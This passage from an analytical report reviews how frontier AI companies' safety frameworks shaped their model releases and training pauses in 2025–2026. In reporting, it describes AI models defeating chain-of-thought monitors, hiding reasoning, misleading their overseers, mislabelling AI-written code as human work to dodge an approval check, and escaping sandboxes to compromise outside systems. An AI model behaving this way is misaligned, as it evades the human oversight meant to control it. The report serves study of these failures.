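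The delay to the secure research environment is easier to defend. Anthropic moved the people working on it to a broader effort to harden its systems, so capability research did not benefit.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it always reserved the right to change the policy. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, makes this point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund go further and argue that Anthropic gave people the impression that the pause was binding, failed to correct it, and lost trust as a result.

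There is no public evidence that Anthropic trained or released a model that the old pause rule should have stopped. In that sense, it kept the promise while it was in force. But people valued the commitment mainly because they thought Anthropic would find it hard to withdraw. Pointing to a right to revise the commitment and an exception in a footnote is a poor answer to people who relied on the headline commitment, especially if Anthropic knew how they understood it.

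thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects more to what remains. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for each decision and also decides which arguments are good, which leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" about releases. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the campaign group praised Anthropic's detailed framework and its commitments to outside audits, yet recommended that it reverse changes it had made in version 3.0. The institute also judged that the frameworks of all the leading companies had "weak teeth".

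### Honest reports or a rule that might not last

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to favour it on balance. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the rule and pause, keep the rule and use the exception, or drop the rule and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that relied on the exception would always be tempted to argue that its models added little to the existing danger. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused.

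Their conclusion is reasonable if those were the only options, but they suggest others, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys a model above a set capability level. Anthropic could have dropped the promises it thought impossible to keep and made firmer ones about things it controlled.

Dropping a rule because it would fail under extreme pressure is also a problem, since the rule may still hold under moderate pressure. In the worked illustration, the company that traded safety against speed kept its gate when delay cost 5 a week, because breaking it would have cost more in lost customers, but broke it when delay cost 10 a week. If it had dropped the gate in advance for that reason, it would have done nine fewer weeks of safety work in the case where delay cost 5 a week. A public promise can work the same way, with lost trust in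 place of lost customers.

Anthropic's own account supports this. The company says the old policy pushed its teams to build the classifiers for ASL-3 by making safeguards a requirement for launching models. A strict rule changed what the company released, and complying was manageable. The reports have so far mostly changed what outsiders know. That is valuable, since outsiders might otherwise never have heard of Model 2 or the contractors' unfiltered conversations. But a report affects a decision only if someone acts on it, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in August without slowing development broadly.

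Anthropic could still pause after losing the promise, and later in 2026 it delayed a training run by six weeks. But without the promise, managers could choose how long such a delay lasted and the conditions for ending it.

The record is fairly clear on the five questions. Safety changed how Anthropic released Opus 4, under a rule the company had written beforehand but partly narrowed at the last moment. Anthropic called the cost reasonable but did not publish it. The rule did not hold as the expected cost rose, because Anthropic removed its commitment to pause before the higher levels came into force. The policy is not known to have stopped any capability work, so Anthropic had no known need to pursue that work another way. The policy reordered capability-first development, and the withdrawal of the pause is strong evidence that it did not replace it.

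## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: what their frameworks changed in their releases

When Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause, no model was known to have triggered it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks, and between March 2025 and November 2026 they released at least a dozen models that those frameworks could have held back. Release dates and most of the safety reports are public, so outsiders can check whether a framework changed a launch date or only added a document to the launch.

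### What each framework would stop

Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times, most recently in April 2026. It is built on Critical Capability Levels. Each level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by a route Google has analysed. Google sets alert thresholds below these levels because a model could otherwise cross a level before the next round of tests. The latest revision added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

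Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the conditions at a critical level depend on what Google wants to do with the model.

| Activity | Model that could help attackers | Model that could greatly speed up AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Further development | Adequate protection of the weights | Adequate protection of the weights |
| Internal use | Adequate protection of the weights | Also an acceptable remaining risk, if the use is "high-risk" |
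| External release | Also an acceptable remaining risk, backed by a safety case | Also an acceptable remaining risk, backed by a safety case |

A bad result on a biology test could therefore stop Google from selling a model, but it would not stop Google from training the model further unless the weights were poorly protected. In the 2024 version, which was stricter on paper, Google wrote that it would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols, if a model reached a threshold before protections were ready.

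The framework also lets Google consider what other public models can do, and how well their developers protect them, when it judges whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If a rival already sells an equally capable model with few safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release adds little danger. This is a reasonable argument about one release, but it does not limit the combined risk from several companies' releases. If five companies each add two units of risk because each considers two acceptable, together they add ten, more than any of them judged acceptable. Google leaves this comparison out of its release rule for models that speed up AI research, where the comparison would be most dangerous, but it can still compare its security with that of rivals.

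It is unclear who at Google makes these decisions, as the framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk (2026) judged the revision an improvement overall but called the governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

Under its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta would not release a model that reached "high" risk until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and it would stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk. However, a model was critical only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than its rivals might not count. In April 2026, Meta replaced this framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, for the first time, loss of control.

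xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, published a draft in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months. It missed that deadline and finished in August. Of the twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, eight had conditions for halting development, including Google's and Meta's but not xAI's.

The August version did set numerical conditions for release, which is rare. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted help with biological or chemical weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs. Anyone can check a rule like this, which is an advantage over a word like "acceptable". But the second limit is very loose. By xAI's own figures, Grok 4 was dishonest 43 per cent of the time, and its successor, Grok 4.1,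 still passed at 49 per cent.

### Late reports and missing tests

A company that launches a model without a safety report may have tested it without publishing the results, which leaves outsiders unable to check the decision to release it when it matters. Or the company may not have tested the model at all, in which case it did not itself know what it was releasing. The table gives the dates for the main launches.

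| Model | Release | Safety document | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short model card, 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | Model card, 1 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Model card, 18 November 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Model card, February 2026, with few test details | None known |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 to vetted experts, 13 October to the public | Full report, October 2026 | Up to 13 days after the restricted release |
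| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 to vetted experts, 10 November to paying customers | Selected results at the preview | Full documentation came later than the preview, if at all |
| Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | Model card, 5 April 2025, with few test results | None |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Report announced 8 April 2026 | Short, if any |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | Gradually from April 2026 | Report, 3 June 2026 | Up to 56 days |
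| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Report, 9 July 2026 | None known |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Model card, 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | Model card, 17 November 2025 | None |

The longest gaps between release and report are mostly from 2025. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so publishing reports on time since then is weak evidence of voluntary commitment. The reports that Google and xAI published on launch day in 2025 are better evidence, because no such law applied yet.

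### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro its most capable model yet but launched it without a safety report. Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the White House in 2023 and at later international meetings. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that the report was "forthcoming". It also called the release experimental, although it made the model available to free users within days. If a company can call a widely available model experimental, it can delay the safety report indefinitely.

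Google published a short model card three weeks after the launch, and a fuller technical report followed. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments.

The evidence suggests that Google tested the model but disclosed the results late. By July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Google with numerical results for the model on chemical and biological dangers, compared with results for other AI systems and people. Google probably did not design and run all these tests after journalists complained. But in March nobody outside the company could confirm that the tests supported the release, and by April the model had been on sale for weeks, which made an unfavourable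 conclusion much more awkward to publish.

### From Deep Think to Gemini 3

Four months later Google did better with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated the day of the launch. Google's tests indicated that the model might have reached the alert threshold for helping people with few resources build weapons of mass destruction. According to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, Google was still evaluating the danger but had already added precautionary safeguards. The framework probably changed the conditions of this release, but there is no sign that it changed the date.

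Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) a few hours before it released the model, and a separate report on the framework's tests the same month. The model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Asked about testing, Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that the company tested a great deal but that nothing could replace "hundreds of millions of users testing something" (Albergotti, 2025, *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3*). This is true of ordinary faults, but it is a poor argument about the dangers the framework covers, because a gate is meant to find those before hundreds of millions of people have the model.

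Disclosure got worse again in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi complained that Google had run the framework's tests but published only a quick summary. The model had reached only the same alert thresholds as Gemini 3 Pro. So a report can be on time and still reveal very little about how the company reached its conclusion.

### Gemini 4 and the thirteen days

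Google's strongest evidence of restraint is its limited initial release of Gemini 4 Argon. On 30 September 2026, Google released the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts to prevent misuse by hackers, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google said it would improve the safeguards before a wider release. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced general availability on 13 October.

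The delay came at a bad time for the business. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* noted that Google had not released a new flagship since November 2025, that OpenAI and Anthropic had moved ahead, and that investors were worried about the late Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google still released Argon to cyber defenders first instead of selling it to everyone at once, which suggests that speed was not its only concern.

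Thirteen days is still a short time, and there are other explanations for the wait. Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for examining models before release, so it may have been waiting partly for officials. Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026) dates the restricted preview of Argon's successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, to 28 October and the wider release to 10 November, which is also 13 days. Two intervals of the same length look more like a standard rollout than a wait whose length depended on the safeguards. A standard rollout can still be useful because early testers may find problems, but it would be more convincing if Google had said what result would have made it wait longer.

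The report on Argon was much fuller than earlier ones, at 217 pages by thezvi's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*. In its main conclusion, which thezvi quotes, Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyberattacks and for biological information. Google also could not rule out the tracked level for stealth, at which a model might get around basic oversight and seriously undermine human control. It did not declare that Argon had reached any of these levels. The contents of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) list outside testing for biological and related weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

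One of Google's main protections against a stealthy model is monitoring its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Thezvi reports that Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has reason to, though doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. Google avoids training the model directly against these monitors, because the model could then learn to hide bad intentions instead of dropping them. This counts in Google's favour, since training against the monitors would have been an easy way to produce better-looking safety figures.

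The framework did not slow work inside the company in the same way. Thousands of Google employees were using Argon before the public had it, and Google gave its own teams and trusted defenders a version without the cyber safeguards. This was consistent with the framework, which requires safeguards against misuse only for external release. Two weeks after Argon's general release, Kavukcuoglu presented Carbon as evidence of "the pace at which we're pushing the frontier forward", in a statement quoted in the Hindustan Times article *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. Kavukcuoglu added that researchers and models were working together to advance capabilities faster.

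That claim seems to conflict with the Argon report, in which Google found that AI had automated some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated it end to end. Both statements can be true, since faster coding need not make research as a whole much faster. But a critical level applies once AI progress becomes substantially faster than historical rates, and Google has a regulatory reason to play down the speed-up as well as a commercial reason to emphasise it.

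Google reported safety results more selectively for Carbon. According to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026), Google said that attempts to cheat on one coding benchmark fell to 0.4 per cent, none of them successful, and that alerts about serious unintended behaviour in its own coding work fell by almost 80 per cent. These are real improvements, but customers want them regardless of any safety framework, and they are little evidence of whether Carbon was closer to a critical level than Argon. Playtech.ro's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) noted that complete technical documentation was not available at the preview.

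### Meta closes its models

Until 2026, Meta released the weights of its main models for anyone to download. Open release makes most safeguards optional, because users can train refusals out of the model and run it without monitoring, and Meta cannot withdraw it. Meta broke with this practice when it launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026, offering the model through its own app and, for selected partners, through a private API preview.

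This may be the largest change in release practice at any of the three companies, and it fits the framework well. Muse Spark 1.1, which followed in July, reached "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons and for cyberattacks before safeguards were applied. Meta (2026) wrote that it had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" and was therefore releasing the model. It could hardly have made that argument for downloadable weights, since anyone who wanted help with such weapons or attacks could have removed the safeguards.

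It is much harder to show that the framework caused Meta's move to closed weights. Muse Spark was already closed in April, before the report on version 1.1, and a closed model is also easier to sell and harder to copy. Meta had a valuable model to protect. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that Muse Spark matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. Safety was at least part of the stated reasoning, since Mark Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to release openly. A fair test would be a future model that Meta considers safe under its framework but commercially valuable. If Meta kept those weights closed too, the framework would explain less of the move away from open releases.

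Timing also weakens the case for the framework's influence. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented the new framework on the day the first Muse model, Muse Spark, launched. Meta had tested the model beforehand, and the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model* describes how its scientists used PropensityBench, an academic test of how agents behave under pressure. But outsiders first saw the new rules alongside a model that had already passed them. The July decision on Muse Spark 1.1 is better evidence, because the rules were by then three months old. Meta admitted that the model had crossed a threshold and added safeguards before release, though it isn't known to have delayed anything.

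The clearest lapse is that Meta gave early users Contemplating, a mode in which several copies of Muse Spark work on a problem together, before it published the mode's safety evidence. The rollout began after the April launch, but systems-analysis.ru's *Muse Spark (Meta AI)* dates the mode's separate safety report to 3 June. Meta concluded in that report, *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, that the extra reasoning had not moved the model to a higher risk level. It is unclear whether Meta had these results when early users got the mode.

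### Grok 4 and Musk's remark

xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, a day after its chatbot on the social network X had praised Hitler. The launch went ahead without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI publicly, one of them calling it "reckless". At that point xAI had only its draft framework, which by its own terms applied to future models not yet in development.

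Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, this was another case of late disclosure, but the evidence is weaker than for Gemini 2.5 Pro because it depends on one adviser's statement. xAI published the model card six weeks later, on the same day as its final framework, so the card cannot establish what xAI knew when it decided to launch.

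xAI documented its later releases better. It published a card for Grok 4.1 on launch day, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use, loss of control, and dangerous capabilities in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. No public evidence shows that any result delayed a Grok model. xAI may have had less reason to delay, since its models were behind the frontier. On one combined index reported by Hindustan Times in late October 2026, Grok 4.7 scored 34 and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 59.

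In September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to pace their progress, Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026). Musk then heavily qualified his agreement, saying, in Outlook India's paraphrase, that research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could choose to withhold new capabilities from the public.

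Musk was talking about the industry and did not promise that xAI would withhold anything. But his remark describes Google's framework quite accurately, because Google restricts release much more than development. There is a good case for this approach when the danger is misuse by the public. It works badly against theft or a model that acts against its own developer, since neither depends on a release. It also means the public knows less about the most capable systems while the company uses them to build the next ones.

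On the five questions, Google has the best record of the three. Its concerns about misuse changed how it released Deep Think, Argon and Carbon, under rules written beforehand, and it held Argon back when delay was commercially awkward. But the known delay was less than two weeks and capability work continued throughout, so this is modest reordering. At Meta, the safeguards on Muse Spark 1.1 are also evidence of reordering, but the larger move to closed models is weak evidence because it has so many commercial explanations. xAI launched Grok 4 before it had a final rule, and the rule it then wrote allowed a model that was dishonest almost half the time, so its record in 2025 is close to decoupling. None of the three is known to have faced a result that would have required it to give up a major release, so it is unclear whether any of their rules would stop one.

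## Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos models, 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of anything it sold, only to selected organisations. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix important systems before any wider release. The public waited 63 days for a model of similar strength, compared with the 13 days Google later took to release Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's own staff had been using Mythos Preview since February.

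### Who got the model and why

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, attributes the restriction largely to cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so very reliably, although Anthropic ran the test without some of the browser's defences.

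Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted programme, reports that the model also found thousands of severe, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. The same skill helps defenders repair software and attackers break into it, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start.

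Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not block suspicious requests, because blocking would also have stopped legitimate defensive work. It therefore relied mostly on choosing trustworthy users to prevent misuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (small chunks of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

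Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted to sell similarly capable models once it had better safeguards.

### The route to general release

On 9 June Anthropic launched one new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, while the Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards removed.

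| Date in 2026 | Change in access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early Mythos Preview | After a 24-hour safety review |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces access for selected organisations | Cybersecurity work only |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5 and Glasswing partners get Mythos 5 | $10 and $50 per million tokens |
| 12 June | All customers lose both models | US government order, later followed by redeployment |
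| 6 October | Security professionals can apply for three tiers of access | Anthropic checks that they qualify |

Fable's safeguards are classifiers that pass risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's apps. They cover cybersecurity and, at launch, most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said they triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average but admitted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It had accepted overly broad safeguards to release Fable safely "as soon as we could". Anthropic therefore shortened the delay by selling a worse product, which is good evidence that it was concerned about safety.

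Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic had found no existing safeguards sufficient. Outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on the new safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. However, Anthropic had not said in April what test result would be good enough, so it was free to decide in June that these results were sufficient.

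Three days later, the US government overruled that decision. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that compliance meant disabling both models for every customer. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so this government-imposed restriction is the only one in this case known to have taken the models away from some of the company's own staff.

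### A decision outside the safety framework

The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require any of the April restrictions, as Anthropic says in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card. The company had concluded under the policy that catastrophic risks remained low, and that the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on the day staff got the model, no longer mentioned cyber operations, so there was no threshold for the ability that worried Anthropic most.

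Something similar happened with biology. In April, Anthropic admitted that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met its policy's threshold for new weapons. It rewrote the threshold in May. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the new model fell below the revised threshold but could still significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

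One exercise shows why this was a difficult judgment. Six teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic then restricted what Fable could do in biology, although the model had not crossed the threshold for new weapons.

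The restricted release is roughly the reverse of decoupling, because Anthropic acted more cautiously than its policy required. It is good evidence that people at Anthropic cared about the danger, but poor evidence that the framework would restrain them if they cared less, since the company chose the restriction and is free to lift it.

Anthropic may also have failed to meet a requirement that did apply. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company published its analysis of the model's risks later than the policy required. Anthropic published the analysis on 7 April, and by its own account many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by then.

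### Chips and publicity

Sceptics had some reason to blame the restriction on a shortage of chips, since capacity was certainly tight in June. But Anthropic responded to that shortage by rationing Fable by price. It included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks and planned to charge extra afterwards until it had more capacity. It could have done the same with Mythos Preview in April. Instead, it refused to sell that model to most customers at any price and limited the others to one kind of work.

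The shortage may still have contributed. Fable cost 60 per cent less per token than Mythos Preview, so it was probably cheaper to run. Because it arrived together with the new safeguards, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company would have released an equally expensive model in June.

The restriction was also excellent publicity, and Anthropic probably benefited from it. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) called the programme "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" the next day. But Anthropic supported its claim of danger with evidence. It described flaws that developers had already fixed, and for many others it published cryptographic hashes, codes that let anyone check later that it had the details in April. The software developer Simon Willison endorsed the restriction on launch day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting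 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). Safety explains the terms of access much better than publicity does.

### What the staff did with it

The restriction did much less to slow Anthropic's own research. Staff had an early version of Mythos Preview 105 days before the public could buy anything comparable. Before wide internal use, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review to check that the model would not damage the company's systems, the first time it had held such a review at that stage. Anthropic wrote in April that staff were using the model for research, model training, security and safeguards, sometimes letting it work without frequent human involvement.

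It is hard to say how much this sped up the next model. Technical staff surveyed by Anthropic estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress had less than doubled, because testing new ideas also takes computing power. It also estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

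Those two figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose progress rises as a fixed power *e* of productivity. A fortyfold gain in productivity would then double progress, so

40^*e* = 2, which gives *e* ≈ 0.19.

The actual fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3, which adds about a month of progress over 105 days. The true head start was smaller, since staff without Mythos Preview would have used Opus 4.6, which everyone could buy. The estimate also depends on people's guesses about their own productivity, which are not very reliable.

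Anthropic's own index of capabilities gave more reason for concern. The company's models had improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the record. Anthropic attributed this to discoveries its human researchers had made with little help from AI, and conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. By June it saw no further acceleration, and said AI's contribution was well short of doubling the pace of progress. METR, which tested Mythos 5, thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time and information to be confident.

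The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products by May 2026. Each engineer was producing eight times as much code per day, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Fable's safeguards widened the gap between insiders and outsiders. One classifier catches requests for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Meanwhile, its own staff were using Mythos 5 extensively for research and engineering.

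A critic quoted by Willison (2026) proposed the opposite arrangement, in which the leading lab would not use its best model for frontier AI work but everyone else could have it. This would remove the lab's advantage, but in April it would also have given criminals a powerful hacking tool. A better rule would restrict both the sale of a new model and the company's own use of it for capability research. Anthropic adopted a modest version that autumn, a 14-day limit on using new models for such research.

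Staff also used Mythos Preview to develop safeguards, so a complete ban on internal use would have hindered that work. But internal use is also risky. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5, Anthropic found nine in which the model worked around a block instead of stopping. In one, it tried to label its code as a human's work because code written by an AI needed a second approval, but a permission check stopped it.

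### The employees who doubt release is safe

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found the unreleased models difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. The most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

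The sources described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some insiders thought the control problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pretraining of a recent model for security reasons.

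More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, too many to dismiss easily as a few unhappy employees. But they were anonymous, and Mills gave no figure for how many of their colleagues agreed. The article is good evidence of a serious argument inside both companies, but not good evidence that either had decided to keep its best models in-house.

Such a decision would protect the public from misuse, at considerable cost in sales, but like Google's focus on release, it would not address the dangers inside the company. Internal models were already very useful to their owners. Mills noted that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reported that researchers also warned that internal testing and use carry their own risks. Anthropic agrees with its worried employees on this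 point in its reply, which is a good argument for requiring a safety check before internal use.

Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model for safety reasons. This is strong evidence that it reordered its priorities in deployment, though it has not published how much the delay cost. Anthropic had no rule that required the restriction or set when it would end, so the case cannot show whether the company would have kept to such a rule as the cost rose. Throughout the restriction, it continued capability work internally, using the withheld model.

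## OpenAI's pauses in training, July to October 2026

Unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview, OpenAI interrupted some of its research. In July 2026, its models left a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks that summer, and paused training again in September after another model got onto the internet. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

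### What stopped and for how long

OpenAI first stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It did this immediately after the July incident, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each job separately before letting it resume.

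OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

The next incident came on 20 September. An AI agent in training had to find obscure information using only a stored copy of the web. It got around the network restrictions, reached a public chatbot, and sent it a test question and then 18 requests for help, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. OpenAI stopped that run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Work resumed on 1 October.

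| What stopped | When | What ended the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Research jobs that could execute code or use internet tools | From July | OpenAI checked the jobs one by one |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks in the summer | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
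| Some smaller experimental runs | Beyond 1 September | OpenAI gave no condition |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Late September to 1 October | A checked repair and further attempts to break the system |

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's November account, puts the last halt at 11 days, counted from the incident to the restart. OpenAI decided on the wider pause after the incident, so that pause was probably a little shorter.

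The September incident seems to have done much less harm than the July one, yet OpenAI stopped more of its work. This suggests the company had become more willing to interrupt research. It may also have been embarrassed, since it had used new security requirements to justify restarting its largest run only 23 days earlier.

### What changed before the August restart

The models involved in the July incident were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI expected the test environment to contain them. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was using for customers at the time of the incident and concluded that they would have prevented it.

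Much of the repair therefore concerned the research environment. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any job that runs code written by a model, and separated risky jobs from the internet and other internal networks. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced accounts' permanent permissions. The strictest rules applied to work on cyberattacks and to Astra, an unreleased model that OpenAI thought might have reached Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework.

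OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on its staff's use of frontier models and on the largest training runs. Some other jobs in which models used tools had been left out. In the new system, classifiers first inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

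When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because the activity stops if the teams are uncertain. In many release decisions, by contrast, companies have treated an unclear result as permission to proceed with extra safeguards.

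OpenAI's other main change was to require more evidence of alignment throughout training. It wanted to see how models behaved in smaller runs before the largest one resumed. It also changed the training itself, for example by improving the reward models, which score a model's behaviour, to discourage unsafe ways of completing a task.

OpenAI based one of its new tests on the July incident. It gave models very hard or impossible cybersecurity tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. With production safeguards off, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack it in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but it is evidence only about Astra in one kind of test. Less than three weeks after OpenAI published the result, a different model in training evaded its restrictions during a search task.

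OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first, so capability research had to wait while those environments were scarce. This could reflect a change in priorities, but OpenAI also needed the safety work to justify restarting the rest. A company that cared only about resuming its largest run might have chosen the same order.

### The safety case that failed in September

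By September OpenAI was using safety cases for training. In the safety case for the affected run, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did produce an alert, but the automatic stop failed, and staff shut the run down by hand two and a half hours later.

That was five times the half-hour OpenAI had set in August for its most serious alerts. It isn't clear that this alert belonged to that category, but an agent in contact with an outside service during supposedly offline training is close to the kind of incident the rule was meant for. OpenAI had partly implemented the safeguard, but it was too slow in this case.

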